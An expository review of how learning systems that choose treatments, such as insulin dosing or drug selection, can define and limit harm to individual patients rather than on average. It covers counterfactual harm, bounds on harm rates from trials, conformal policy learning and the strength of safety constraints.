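# Keeping every individual safe while a system learns: definitions, methods and medical use

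## Safe on average and safe for each person

Some computer systems learn by treating patients. They choose a dose of insulin or another drug, or the strength of a nerve stimulator, record what happens to the patient, and adjust their later choices. Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning, and they use the term safe exploration for preventing injuries while the system learns. Designers usually judge such a system by an average, such as the mean benefit over all patients or the mean rate of side effects. A system can do well on that measure and still leave many people worse off, especially those it treats early, when it has little evidence.

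*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a mild example, a trial that enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users. In one of its four groups, a program sent each person a daily message to encourage walking. It chose among 12 *actions* (six themes, each at two times of day) based on the person's *state*, which included age, survey answers, recent step counts and the day of the week. A rule that picks an action from such facts is a *policy*. The *reward* is the number the policy should raise, here the change in steps over the next 24 hours relative to the same person's habits before the study. On some days the program picked one of the 12 actions at random instead of the one with the highest predicted reward. This is *exploration*, which means taking an action partly to learn its effect. Every week the researchers recomputed the policy from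 all the messages and step counts. After a month the group walked 296 steps a day more than people without messages. After two months the lead was 210 steps, and the difference from people who got random messages was no longer statistically significant. Problems like this, in which each decision gets its own outcome and does not change later situations, are called *bandits*.

A badly chosen walking message does little damage, but a badly chosen drug can do serious harm, so the designer needs another number, the *cost*, which measures the unwanted effect separately from the benefit. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) describes a patient whose inflammation suggests a large benefit from a drug but whose weak kidneys suggest a large toxic effect. In a single score, the benefit could offset the toxicity. With two scores, the designer can cap the toxicity and look for benefit under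 the cap. This cap is a *constraint*, which can range from a loose limit on average toxicity to a strict limit on what each patient actually suffers.

### Harm during learning

A finished system has a fixed policy, so testers can try it on a few thousand people, count the injuries, and estimate a rate that should hold for the next few thousand if they resemble the first. A system that is still learning has no single injury rate, because its policy changes between the fifth patient and the fiftieth. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials of algorithms that updated while participants were in treatment, and argues that such algorithms need monitoring beyond what ordinary trials provide.

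The first people affected by a learning system face its least informed decisions. According to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every action is in a sense exploratory while its consequences remain uncertain, and any action may end in catastrophe. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, discusses trials that shift their randomization toward whichever treatment is ahead. The earliest patients gain little or nothing from the shift, because there are almost no results to guide it. Patients can't all wait for better odds, because somebody has to enroll first and the sickest can't delay. Christopher Palmer has defended the arrangement as ordinary medical progress, "treating tomorrow's patients better than today's". Sim rejects the comparison because in ordinary care nobody decides when a patient falls ill. This seems right, since the designers of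 a trial do decide how it treats its first patients.

In bandit research, *regret* is the benefit lost while learning, compared with the best policy that obeys the same constraint. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, point out that in a clinical trial the patients on the worse treatment bear this loss. But regret is a total over the whole run, so it can be small even if one person suffers a severe loss, and missing out on a benefit is different from suffering an injury. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, make this distinction for systems that learn in use, tolerating poor performance during learning but not unsafe behavior. However, they define safety in each round of learning as a limit on expected cost, which is again an average.

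### An average gain of two points

Suppose that a treatment raises an outcome by 10 points for 60% of people and lowers it by 10 points for the other 40%. The average change is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points.

In an example with proportions from *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026), the policy that maximizes the average outcome treats everybody and leaves two people in five worse off than they would have been without treatment. The paper proposes capping the probability that a new person does worse under the policy than without treatment, which is one of several ways to define harm. This cap offers protection, but only at the group level, because the probability is taken over both the past data and the draw of the new person. A 5% cap still allows an expected 50 people in 1,000 to be harmed, and it does not specify which people.

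Collecting more data does not solve the problem. Suppose an investigator could measure each person's change directly, which no real trial allows. After ten people, the investigator would find an average loss in about one run in six and might wrongly drop the treatment. After 100 people, the investigator would find an average loss in about 2% of runs. By then it is nearly certain that the treatment helps on average, so the policy treats everybody and continues to harm 40% of them.

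Accepting a slightly lower average outcome can sometimes greatly reduce harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an invented example in which four patients each receive either surgery or medication on two occasions. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the decisions. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and is worse in a quarter of them. Designers of real systems may face a less favourable trade-off, and they cannot look up the outcomes in a table.

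### Three sources of uncertainty

Whether a system could spare the 40% depends on why it fails to identify them in advance. The reason could be estimation error, unseen differences between people, or chance.

*Estimation error* is the difference between the system's estimate from its data and the true value for the population. In the example, it leaves the investigator unsure whether the average change is 2 points or perhaps −1. Individual changes have a standard deviation of about 9.8 points, so the standard error of the average is about 3.1 points after ten people, 0.98 after 100 and 0.098 after 10,000.

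*Unseen differences* are lasting traits that affect a person's response but are missing from the system's records. Suppose the 40% carry a gene variant. If the clinic measures it, the policy can treat only the other 60%, which raises the average over everyone from 2 points to 6 and makes nobody worse. If the clinic does not measure it, patients who will gain and patients who will lose look identical in the data, however many patients are added. The simulated diabetes clinic in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes unseen differences by design. Its patients differ in their sensitivity to insulin and in how they absorb and clear it, and the learning program receives none of these values.

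*Chance* is variation within one person. Perhaps there is no gene, and everybody has a 60% chance of gaining and a 40% chance of losing each time they take the treatment. One round would produce the same figures as before, but ten rounds would produce different ones. If the changes add up, a fixed trait means that 60% of people gain 100 points and 40% lose 100, whereas under pure chance everybody has an expected gain of 20 points. Repeating the treatment in one patient therefore helps distinguish a fixed trait from chance. *N-of-1 trials* compare treatments repeatedly in a single person, and according to *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, a set of them can separate real differences in response between patients from other variation.

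*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in classifiers, explains that adding more cases with the same measurements reduces uncertainty about the model but not the remaining variation. The paper adds that measuring more features per case can reduce that variation, but sometimes makes estimation harder.

Xu and Mazaheri (2026), in *Estimating Aleatoric Uncertainty in the Causal Treatment Effect*, express the division as a formula. Write Y(1) for a person's outcome with treatment, Y(0) for the same person's outcome without it, and X for what the records contain. Then

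Var[Y(1) − Y(0)] = Var[average effect given X] + E[Var(Y(1) given X) + Var(Y(0) given X)].

The variance on the right is the part that the records explain, and the expectation is the remainder, which combines unseen differences and chance. Neither depends on the number of people in the study. The formula assumes that Y(1) and Y(0) are uncorrelated among people with the same records, and an ordinary trial cannot check this because it never observes both outcomes in one person. Xu and Mazaheri illustrate this with two imaginary populations. In the first, treatment changes nothing for anybody. In the second, each person's outcomes with and without treatment are independent draws from the same bell curve, so many people gain and many lose. The average effect is zero in both, and a trial would find the same spread of outcomes in its treated and untreated groups. But the variance of the individual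 effect is 0 in the first population and 2 in the second.

Collecting more data also doesn't remove all of the error in an estimate. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk at each of several sample sizes and applied them all to the same 100 patients. With the method held fixed, the estimates for one patient spanned an average range of 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when each model learned from 400 people, and 0.04 when each learned from 10,000. When the researchers also varied the modeling method, the way of measuring the tumor and the hospital that supplied the data, the range at 10,000 people was 0.39. The models performed well on the population throughout. Barreñada and colleagues add that a patient's "individual" risk is the rate among people with the same recorded values,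 so recording different information puts the patient in a different group, with a different risk.

A stated probability of safety may cover only some of these sources. Dragazis and Pacchiano separate two such probabilities. The first, δ′, is the accepted chance that their estimate of toxicity is off by more than the allowed margin. The second, δ, is the accepted chance that a patient's actual toxicity exceeds the limit even though the estimate is sound. But their noise term contains unobserved physiology as well as measurement error, so δ mixes unseen differences between patients with chance. With δ at 5%, one patient in twenty might exceed the limit at every dose, or every patient might exceed it at one dose in twenty, which are very different risks for the person taking the drug.

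### From "do no harm" to safe exploration

Medicine faced this problem long before computers chose doses. *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 statement of research ethics by a US national commission, cites the Hippocratic maxim "do no harm" and notes that Claude Bernard extended it to research. He held that a researcher should not injure one person, no matter how much others might benefit. Bernard's rule forbids giving everybody the 60/40 treatment, whatever its average effect. The difficulty, the commission adds, is that even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and this learning may itself expose people to risk.

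In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration in a short list of safety problems and called it arguably the most studied of them. They objected that common methods explore by choosing actions at random or by treating untried actions optimistically, and so make no attempt to avoid danger. In a video game this loses some points, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground. A designer can program a specific way to avoid each accident if the possible accidents are few and all known beforehand, but neither condition is safe to assume for a new drug. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) defines safe exploration as minimizing the undesirable behavior or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. This definition leaves open whether to add up the harm across everyone or count it for each person.

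Amodei and colleagues also suggested doing as much of the exploration as possible in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. They expected some real-world exploration to remain necessary, and diabetes research shows why. In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration recognized the field's standard simulator, UVA/Padova, as a way to test insulin control algorithms. But according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions left out the daily rhythm of insulin sensitivity, so the same meal gave the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Even if a program had trained on those versions for a million simulated days and brought its estimation error close to zero, it could not have learned that a real patient needs a different dose in the morning. A 2017 version added the rhythm and produced curves close to those that real glucose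 monitors record.

*Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, cautioned that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in the body, and described simulation as useful for testing extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. *DiabAgent* (2026) likewise acknowledges that the gap between its simulator and real physiology limits what its results imply for patients. In Wendl and colleagues' method, the designer states an assumed limit on how far reality departs from the simulator, and the program's fallback policy must satisfy the constraint even in the worst case within that limit. The protection therefore depends on whether the assumed limit is correct, which only observations of real people can test.

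### The price of forbidding all risk

Forbidding every action that carries any chance of harm can prevent both learning and treatment. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, a zero dose is always safe because it produces no toxicity. It also produces no information, so their algorithm leaves zero-dose rounds out of its calculations. If every patient received a zero dose, no one would learn whom the drug helps, and the patients' disease would go untreated.

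Exploring without restraint does no better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider a learner guaranteed to become, in time, as good as possible in any environment that follows computable laws. Such a learner has to keep trying everything, since a neglected option might turn out to be better. They prove that, unless the environment can offer almost perfect rewards forever, every conceivable event then either happens or becomes permanently impossible, with probability 1. Such events include the learner destroying itself, which the title refers to, and, in medicine, a fatal overdose.

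The theorem concerns unlimited time and a guarantee of optimality in every computable world. No medical system needs that guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues give it up themselves in the learner they propose, which leaves exploration to a mentor, asks for help less and less often, and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor. In medicine, the existing treatment can play a part similar to the mentor's. It is the *baseline*, which is the standard of comparison for a new policy and the treatment to fall back on when the evidence for anything else is too weak.

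## Defining harm to an individual

A designer can define harm to a person in two ways. With an *absolute limit*, the designer specifies a bad event, such as a glucose level below a set value or a severe side effect, and counts everybody who suffers it. A person suffers *counterfactual harm* if their outcome is worse than it would have been under the baseline. An absolute limit is easier to check, because a monitor or a nurse can record the event when it happens. But sick people suffer bad events with or without treatment, so a designer who only counts events can misjudge a treatment's effect.

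### Equal death rates, unequal harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so neither an absolute limit on deaths nor an algorithm that uses only death rates can distinguish them. But half of the people whom treatment 2 kills would have survived without it, so it harms 10% of all patients, while treatment 1 harms nobody. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

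Their definition follows what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, in which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. The comparison needs a specific alternative to the action, which may be a placebo when the question is about a drug, or standard practice when it is about a doctor's negligence. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies the idea to software that advises human experts. The alternative there is the expert working alone, so harm can occur only if the expert would have been right without the software.

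Richens and colleagues also measure the size of a harm, as the expected amount by which the alternative would have beaten the actual outcome, counting zero for people who did at least as well. Benefit is the same quantity in the other direction, so the change in the average outcome equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 30 points and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 40 points and a harm of 10. Both raise the average equally, so maximizing the average doesn't favor either one. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an extra λ times the harm from the average, where λ expresses how much worse a harm is than a missed benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Using this method on a dose-response model fitted to trial data, they found doses that were significantly less harmful than the usual choice and just as effective.

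Ek and Zachariah (2025), in *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, try to protect patients without comparing the same person's outcomes with and without treatment. They limit the *treatment risk*, which is the share of treated patients who do not recover and so bear the side effects for nothing. In their example, 80% of untreated patients do not recover, whatever their age. Among treated patients, that share rises steadily from 0 at age 30 to 50% at age 80. If ages are evenly spread, treating everybody gives a treatment risk of 25%, and a limit of 10% would restrict treatment to people aged 50 or under. A 60-year-old would then go untreated, even though treatment would cut their risk of not recovering from 80% to 30%. The main weakness of absolute limits in a sick population is that they can withhold treatment from people who have a great deal to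 gain.

### Four types of patient

Statisticians call Y(0) and Y(1) *potential outcomes*. Here, Y(0) is the outcome under the baseline. If each outcome can only be a success or a failure, there are four types of people. Peña (2023), in *On the Probability of Immunity*, calls them immune (success either way), doomed (failure either way), benefited (success only with the treatment) and harmed (success only without it).

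We observe only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so a patient's record can sometimes rule out harm but can never establish it. A patient who takes the new treatment and succeeds is either immune or benefited, so the treatment did no harm. A patient who fails under the baseline would not have been harmed by switching. But a patient who takes the new treatment and fails is either doomed or harmed, and the record cannot show which.

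The *harm rate* is the share of a population that is of the harmed type. A randomized trial measures the success rate under each treatment, and the difference between these rates equals the share of people who benefit minus the share who are harmed. A gain of 10 percentage points could mean that 10% benefit and nobody is harmed, or that 50% benefit and 40% are harmed.

### What a perfect trial can show

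Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out how much can be learned from the trial about the harm rate when outcomes are yes or no. In general, even a perfect trial with unlimited participants can only place the rate in an interval.

Suppose 50% of people succeed under the baseline and 60% under the new treatment. Either of the following populations of 100 people would produce these results.

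| Type | Under the baseline | Under the new treatment | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | Success | Success | 50 | 10 |
| Benefited | Failure | Success | 10 | 50 |
| Harmed | Success | Failure | 0 | 40 |
| Doomed | Failure | Failure | 40 | 0 |

Write p₀ for the success rate under the baseline and p₁ for the rate under the new treatment. The harm rate cannot exceed p₀, because only people who succeed under the baseline can lose by switching. Nor can it exceed 1 − p₁, because everybody whom the treatment harms is among its failures. And if the success rate falls, at least that many people must have lost. So

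max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁),

which gives an interval from 0 to 40% in the example. Kallus proves that these bounds are the tightest that the data allow. The interval shrinks to a single number only if, for practically everybody whose treatment would change, the records already predict the outcome under one of the two treatments with certainty.

Records that predict outcomes well, but not perfectly, can still lower the limit on the harm rate. Suppose a blood test splits the same population into two equal groups. In the first, the new treatment raises the success rate from 90% to 95%, so the harm rate is at most 5%, the share who fail under the new treatment. In the second, it raises the success rate from 10% to 25%, so the harm rate is at most 10%, the share who succeed under the baseline. The average of the two limits is 7.5%, down from 40%, without adding any participants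 to the trial. The relevant limit for an individual is their own group's, so a patient in the second group can learn only that their probability of doing worse than under the baseline is between 0 and 10%.

Splitting the population can also reveal harm. If the rates instead went from 90% to 80% in the first group and from 10% to 40% in the second, the overall rates would still be 50% and 60%. But switching would harm at least 10% of the first group, and between 5% and 15% of the whole population.

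Adding records of people who chose their own treatment can also narrow the interval. In an example from Peña, a trial finds that 76% of patients recover with a drug and 31% recover without it, so the harm rate is at most 24%. In a second study, patients choose whether to take the drug. Anyone in that study who would recover only with the drug must be either a user who recovered or a non-user who did not. These two groups make up about 61% of the patients, so at most 61% of people can benefit. The benefit rate exceeds the harm rate by 45 points, the difference between the trial's two recovery rates, so the harm rate is at most 16%. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl worked out when such a combination of studies can show that a treatment harms nobody. The method requires both studies to describe the same population.

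The importance of the remaining uncertainty depends on how heavily harms are weighted. In the example with rates of 50% and 60%, the new treatment is better by the harm-penalized score as long as λ times the harm rate is no more than 10 points. If the harm rate could be as high as 40%, the treatment is certain to score better only when a harm counts for at most 1.25 times as much as a benefit. With the blood test, which limits the possible harm rate to 7.5%, a harm could count for up to 2.3 times as much as a benefit.

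### Treating people only when harm is unlikely

Jin and Egami's *conformal policy learning* turns the upper bound into a rule for choosing whom to treat. It uses data from a finished experiment with yes/no outcomes and keeps the harm rate below the designer's cap, α. Part of the data trains a model to predict each person's chance of success with and without the treatment. The method then scores each person by dividing their predicted gain by the upper bound on their probability of harm. It uses the rest of the data, the calibration set, to check how often people with high scores might have been harmed.

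Since nobody can identify the people who did suffer harm, the program flags those who might have: treated people who failed and untreated people who succeeded. It reduces the number of false flags by using, for each kind of person, only the arm of the experiment that gives the lower limit. In the group that goes from 90% to 95%, it looks at the treated people and flags the 5% who failed. In the group that goes from 10% to 25%, it looks at the untreated people and flags the 10% who succeeded. For a new person, it computes a *p-value*, which is small when few flagged people look as promising:

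p = (1 + number of flagged people with an equal or better score) / (1 + number of people in the calibration set).

The new person gets the treatment if p is at most α and the predicted gain is positive. With 999 people in the calibration set and an α of 5%, p is within the limit if no more than 49 flagged people have a score equal to or better than the new person's.

To see why this works, suppose the calibration set and the new person form a queue, with everybody whom the treatment would harm at the front, in order of score. If the new person comes from the same population, they are equally likely to be in any place, so the probability that they are in the first 5% is at most 5%. The flags cover everybody whom the treatment would harm, so the program can treat a new person who would be harmed only if that person is in the first 5%. Poor predictions cause the program to treat fewer of the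 people who would gain, but in a randomized experiment they do not raise the harm rate above the limit. With data from ordinary practice, the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if the designer has correctly modeled either who receives treatment or how people respond to it.

Jin and Egami tested the method on an experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. The chatbot succeeded with 27% of participants, while 10% changed their minds without it. Without further records, the harm rate could therefore have been as high as 10%. With records of people's beliefs, background and attitudes, the estimated upper bound on the harm rate was 3.9% if all 667 people in the test set were treated. The treatment rule had to keep this bound within a limit of 2.5%. It selected 605 people for treatment, which gave an estimated bound of 2.5% and a success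 rate of 25%. That estimated bound has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so one test of this size cannot confirm that the rule met the limit.

The limit also applies to the rate of harm among everyone the program considers, treated or not. Jin and Egami point out that a program could trivially meet a limit of α by treating a random share α of people. If a rule with a 5% limit treats only one person in ten, as many as half of the treated people could be harmed. A patient offered the treatment would want to know the rate of harm among treated people, which the guarantee does not limit.

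### Putting a price on harm

Li and colleagues extend counterfactual harm to series of decisions and to outcomes on a numerical scale. Their *counterfactually safe reinforcement learning* penalizes harm instead of setting a limit on it. The designer chooses a reference action, such as the milder drug. For each decision in the data, the program estimates the harm rate relative to the reference action among patients in the same state. It multiplies this rate by a weight, β, and subtracts the result from the recorded outcome. A standard learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest total of adjusted outcomes. A larger β penalizes harm more heavily. Some value of β gives the same policy as a chosen limit on total harm, but the designer does not know in advance which value.

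To estimate a single harm rate instead of an interval, the method needs an assumption about ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If these outcomes follow bell curves, then

harm rate = Φ(−d / s), with s² = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀.

Here d is the average gain over the reference action, σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations under the two actions, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the average gain is 5 points and both standard deviations are 10. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5, 13% if ρ is 0.9 and zero if ρ is 1, although a trial would produce the same data in all four cases.

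No experiment can measure ρ, so Ek and Zachariah object to an earlier method that assumed it was zero or more. The usual defense of this assumption, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) report in *Counterfactual Harm*, is that healthier patients tend to do better under any treatment. This is plausible for many drugs, but it can fail for treatments that cause injuries of their own. Treatment 2 above kills one patient in five regardless of how the patient would have fared without it, so its ρ is zero. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

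They did so on monthly records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over five years. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 27%. A penalty of 3 cut the harm rate by about half and lowered the outcome to between 5.3 and 5.7, depending on ρ. A penalty of 7 cut the harm rate by almost three quarters and lowered the outcome to about 5. With either penalty, the policy did better than the drug choices in the records, which had an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%.

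These harm rates are calculated from the formula and are not counts of injured patients. The reported rate for the policy that ignored harm is also 26.8% at all three values of ρ, although the formula implies that it should change with ρ. The results are therefore weak evidence that the correlation assumption does not matter.

Both methods learn from data already collected. Neither is used to decide how to treat the people who supplied the data, and any harm to them happened before learning began.

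### A harm limit that no rule could meet

Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, warn that a strict limit on harm may be impossible to meet in practice. Their method first tests whether a treatment's effect differs between patients, then selects for treatment those whose predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. It considers only thresholds at which the estimated harm among treated patients is at most 10%. No threshold met this limit in simulations of three kinds of trial, each repeated 200 times, or in ACTG 175, a real HIV trial that compared zidovudine alone with combinations of two drugs. Among 1,578 patients in ACTG 175, there was good evidence that the effect varied (p = 0.002), but the estimated harm was between 32% and 34% at every threshold.

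Xi and colleagues attribute this to the data and the strictness of the limit, because no threshold can succeed if more than 10% of treated patients do not benefit. But their way of counting harm also contributes. They define harm as an average effect, among similar patients, at or below a chosen margin. Since they cannot observe this effect, they substitute a number calculated from each patient's own result. In the HIV analysis, the margin was zero and the outcome was yes or no. The formula therefore gives a negative number, which counts as harm, for every patient who took a combination and fell ill, and for every patient who took zidovudine alone and stayed well. Many of these patients would have had the same outcome on the other treatment.

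This way of counting makes even a harmless treatment look dangerous. In the population with the least possible harm in the table above, switching treatments hurts nobody. Yet in an evenly randomized trial, this method would count 40% of the treated patients and 50% of the untreated ones as harmed, or 45% overall. The figure of 32% to 34% is therefore not evidence that combination therapy harmed a third of the patients. With figures this high, a designer can set a limit of 10%, find that no policy meets it, and still not know whether any policy is unsafe.

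### Rankings that go in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud raise a more basic objection about choices among three or more treatments with more than two possible outcomes. They imagine patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that may later become active and kill. The outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

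| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Death (1/6) | Latent tuberculosis (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (1/2) | Cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (5/6) | Cure without side effects (1/6) |

A clinic adopts a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with no treatment, so the clinic adopts them. Weak antibiotics benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients compared with strong ones, so the clinic switches again. But weak antibiotics leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than no treatment would have, so the clinic would have rejected them at the start.

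This happens because the rule counts how many people gain or lose, not by how much. Saving a patient from death counts the same as sparing a patient some nausea. Sawant and Stensrud propose assigning a number, or *utility*, to every outcome and calling a treatment harmful if it lowers the average utility. A ranking by average utility cannot be circular, and a trial can measure the averages without any assumption about ρ. But the ranking depends on the utilities chosen, and Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that suitable utilities can produce any order of the three options. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 from worst to best outcome, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment comes last. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed.

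Their alternative also lacks the protection that counterfactual harm was meant to provide. It uses an average, so one person's gain can cancel another's loss. By this measure, the 60/40 treatment causes no harm, and Richens and colleagues' two treatments are equivalent.

The circle cannot arise with yes/no outcomes, and the disagreement is narrower. The benefit rate minus the harm rate equals the difference in success rates, so anyone who weights the two equally makes the same decisions under either definition. The harm rate changes a decision only for someone who thinks taking a good outcome away from one person is worse than failing to provide one to another. Medicine's "do no harm" suggests that many doctors think so. Sawant and Stensrud reply that a doctor cannot know beforehand which patients a treatment will make worse off, and has to weigh the risks of each option anyway. That is true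 for a single patient, but it does not show that a policy for thousands of patients should ignore how many are made worse off.

A designer can also avoid the circle by keeping one baseline. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics harm between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients and weak ones harm between 2/3 and 5/6, so the strong ones are clearly less harmful. The risk of circling is greatest for a learning system that makes each successful treatment its new baseline, because it could follow the clinic's path automatically.

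### Which definition to use

An absolute limit works best for events that almost never happen under the baseline, such as a severe allergic reaction to a new drug, because the two definitions then nearly agree. If 1% of people have the event under the baseline and 10% have it under the new treatment, the harm rate is between 9% and 10% by Kallus's bounds. An absolute limit also makes sense for events that are dangerous whatever their cause. People who take insulin sometimes have low glucose on their usual doses, so some of the lows under a new program would have happened anyway, but each one still needs to be prevented. Cancer trials also define toxicity by an absolute limit, which each trial's protocol sets.

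The harm rate works better for deaths, relapses and other events that the disease itself often causes. It requires data on both treatments, a fixed baseline, and records good enough to make the interval narrow. For graded outcomes, the designer must also decide how large a loss counts as harm, or weight losses by their size. Average utility can rank several treatments consistently if patients and doctors agree on the numbers, but a designer who wants to protect the minority who lose must add a separate limit.

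A system that has just begun to learn has too few results to predict how different kinds of patients respond. Its upper bound on the harm rate may therefore be 40% or more, and a strict cap on that rate would rule out nearly every new treatment. The designer can instead start with an absolute limit on events that staff can see and count, which works from the first patient, and add a cap on the harm rate once there are enough results from both treatments.

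## Choosing how strong a promise to make

After defining harm, a designer has to decide how firmly to rule it out. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. Three limit an expected cost, one limits the probability that anything goes wrong, and three allow no violation.

Suppose a program gives a single dose of a drug to each of 300 people. Cᵢ is the toxicity score of person i, which can't be negative, and Xᵢ is what the records contain about that person. Anyone who scores above the limit, τ = 10, has to go to hospital. The table uses this example to show what each promise means for one person, from the weakest promise to the strongest.

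| Constraint | Formula | What it allows to happen to one person |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C₁ + … + C₃₀₀] ≤ 300τ | Certain injury, if other people suffer less |
| Average cost within a group | E[Cᵢ given that i is in G] ≤ τ for each chosen group G | Certain injury, if others in the group suffer less |
| Expected cost at every decision | E[Cᵢ given Xᵢ and the dose] ≤ τ for every i | Frequent scores above 10, if the expected score is not |
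| Realized cost for each person | P(Cᵢ ≤ τ given Xᵢ and the dose) ≥ 1 − δ for every i | A chance δ of an injury of any size |
| No violation in the whole run | P(Cᵢ ≤ τ for all i) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ now per run | A chance δ of an injury of any size, shared with everyone else |
| No violation with probability one | P(Cᵢ ≤ τ for all i) = 1 | No score above 10 |

### From averages to individuals

The limit on expected total cost allows 3,000 points for 300 people. The program could meet it by giving 30 people a score of 100 and everybody else a score of 0. If 30 of the people have weak kidneys, they could be the 30 who are injured. A separate limit for people with weak kidneys prevents this, because an average of 10 in that group allows at most three scores of 100. But the designer must identify the group in advance, and within it one person's good result can still offset another's injury.

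Limiting the expected cost of every decision stops people's results from offsetting each other, so nobody can face more than a 10% chance of scoring 100. This does not necessarily reduce the number of injuries, since about 30 people would still score 100 if all 300 faced that 10% chance. The limit also allows smaller violations to become common. If scores vary symmetrically around their expected value, about half of the people given a dose with an expected score of exactly 10 will go to hospital.

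The same problem arises when one patient receives many doses and the designer limits the expected total over the treatment. In *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, Lu and Yi (2026) point out that such a limit may not control rare cases with very high totals. They instead require the total to stay within a budget with probability at least 1 − δ.

A realized-cost constraint directly limits the probability of harm, but not the size of the harm. A 1% chance of scoring 2,000 satisfies the constraint at δ = 1%, although the expected score is 20, twice the limit. The order in the table is therefore not strict. A designer who worries about extreme injuries needs to limit the expected cost as well.

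The stronger promise also means smaller doses. Dragazis and Pacchiano prove that a dose satisfies the realized-cost constraint if

g × (m + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ,

where m is the person's expected toxicity at the full dose, κ measures how widely toxicity varies, and g is the fraction of the full dose's effect. Take m = 10 and κ = 5, and assume that toxicity is proportional to the dose. A limit on expected cost would allow the full dose. The realized-cost constraint allows 45% of it at δ = 5%, 40% at δ = 1%, and 32% at δ = 1 in 6,000. Most of the loss comes from protecting individuals at all, and making δ 60 times smaller costs relatively little more. But this is true only if large deviations are about as rare as in a bell curve and shrink with the dose. An allergic reaction that strikes one person in 500 at any dose breaks the assumption, and no reduction short of zero would help.

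### Dividing the risk among 300 people

A δ of 1% per person sounds strict, but over 300 people it means that the expected number of people harmed is three. If the injuries are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

A δ of 1% per person and a δ of 1% per run are therefore very different promises.

Suppose that the designer wants a 95% chance that nobody is harmed. The usual tool is the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality:

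P(at least one person is harmed) ≤ δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ₃₀₀.

A run that harms two people counts twice on the right-hand side, so the sum can overestimate the chance of an injury but never underestimate it. Setting the sum to 5% and dividing it equally among 300 people limits each person's risk to 0.05/300, or 1 in 6,000. If the injuries are independent, the exact limit is about 1 in 5,850, so the bound is only slightly stricter than necessary. With larger risks the bound is useless. At 1% per person, the sum is 300%, which gives no information because a probability can't exceed 100%.

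The union bound does not require independence. This matters because people treated by the same program are exposed to the same mistakes. A program might, for example, have a 1% chance of overdosing everybody and otherwise harm nobody. Each person's risk is still 1% and the expected number harmed is still three, but the chance of at least one injury is 1%, compared with 95% if injuries were independent. This program satisfies a whole-run limit of 5% even though one run in a hundred harms all 300 people, because the limit applies to the chance that anyone is harmed and not to the number of people harmed.

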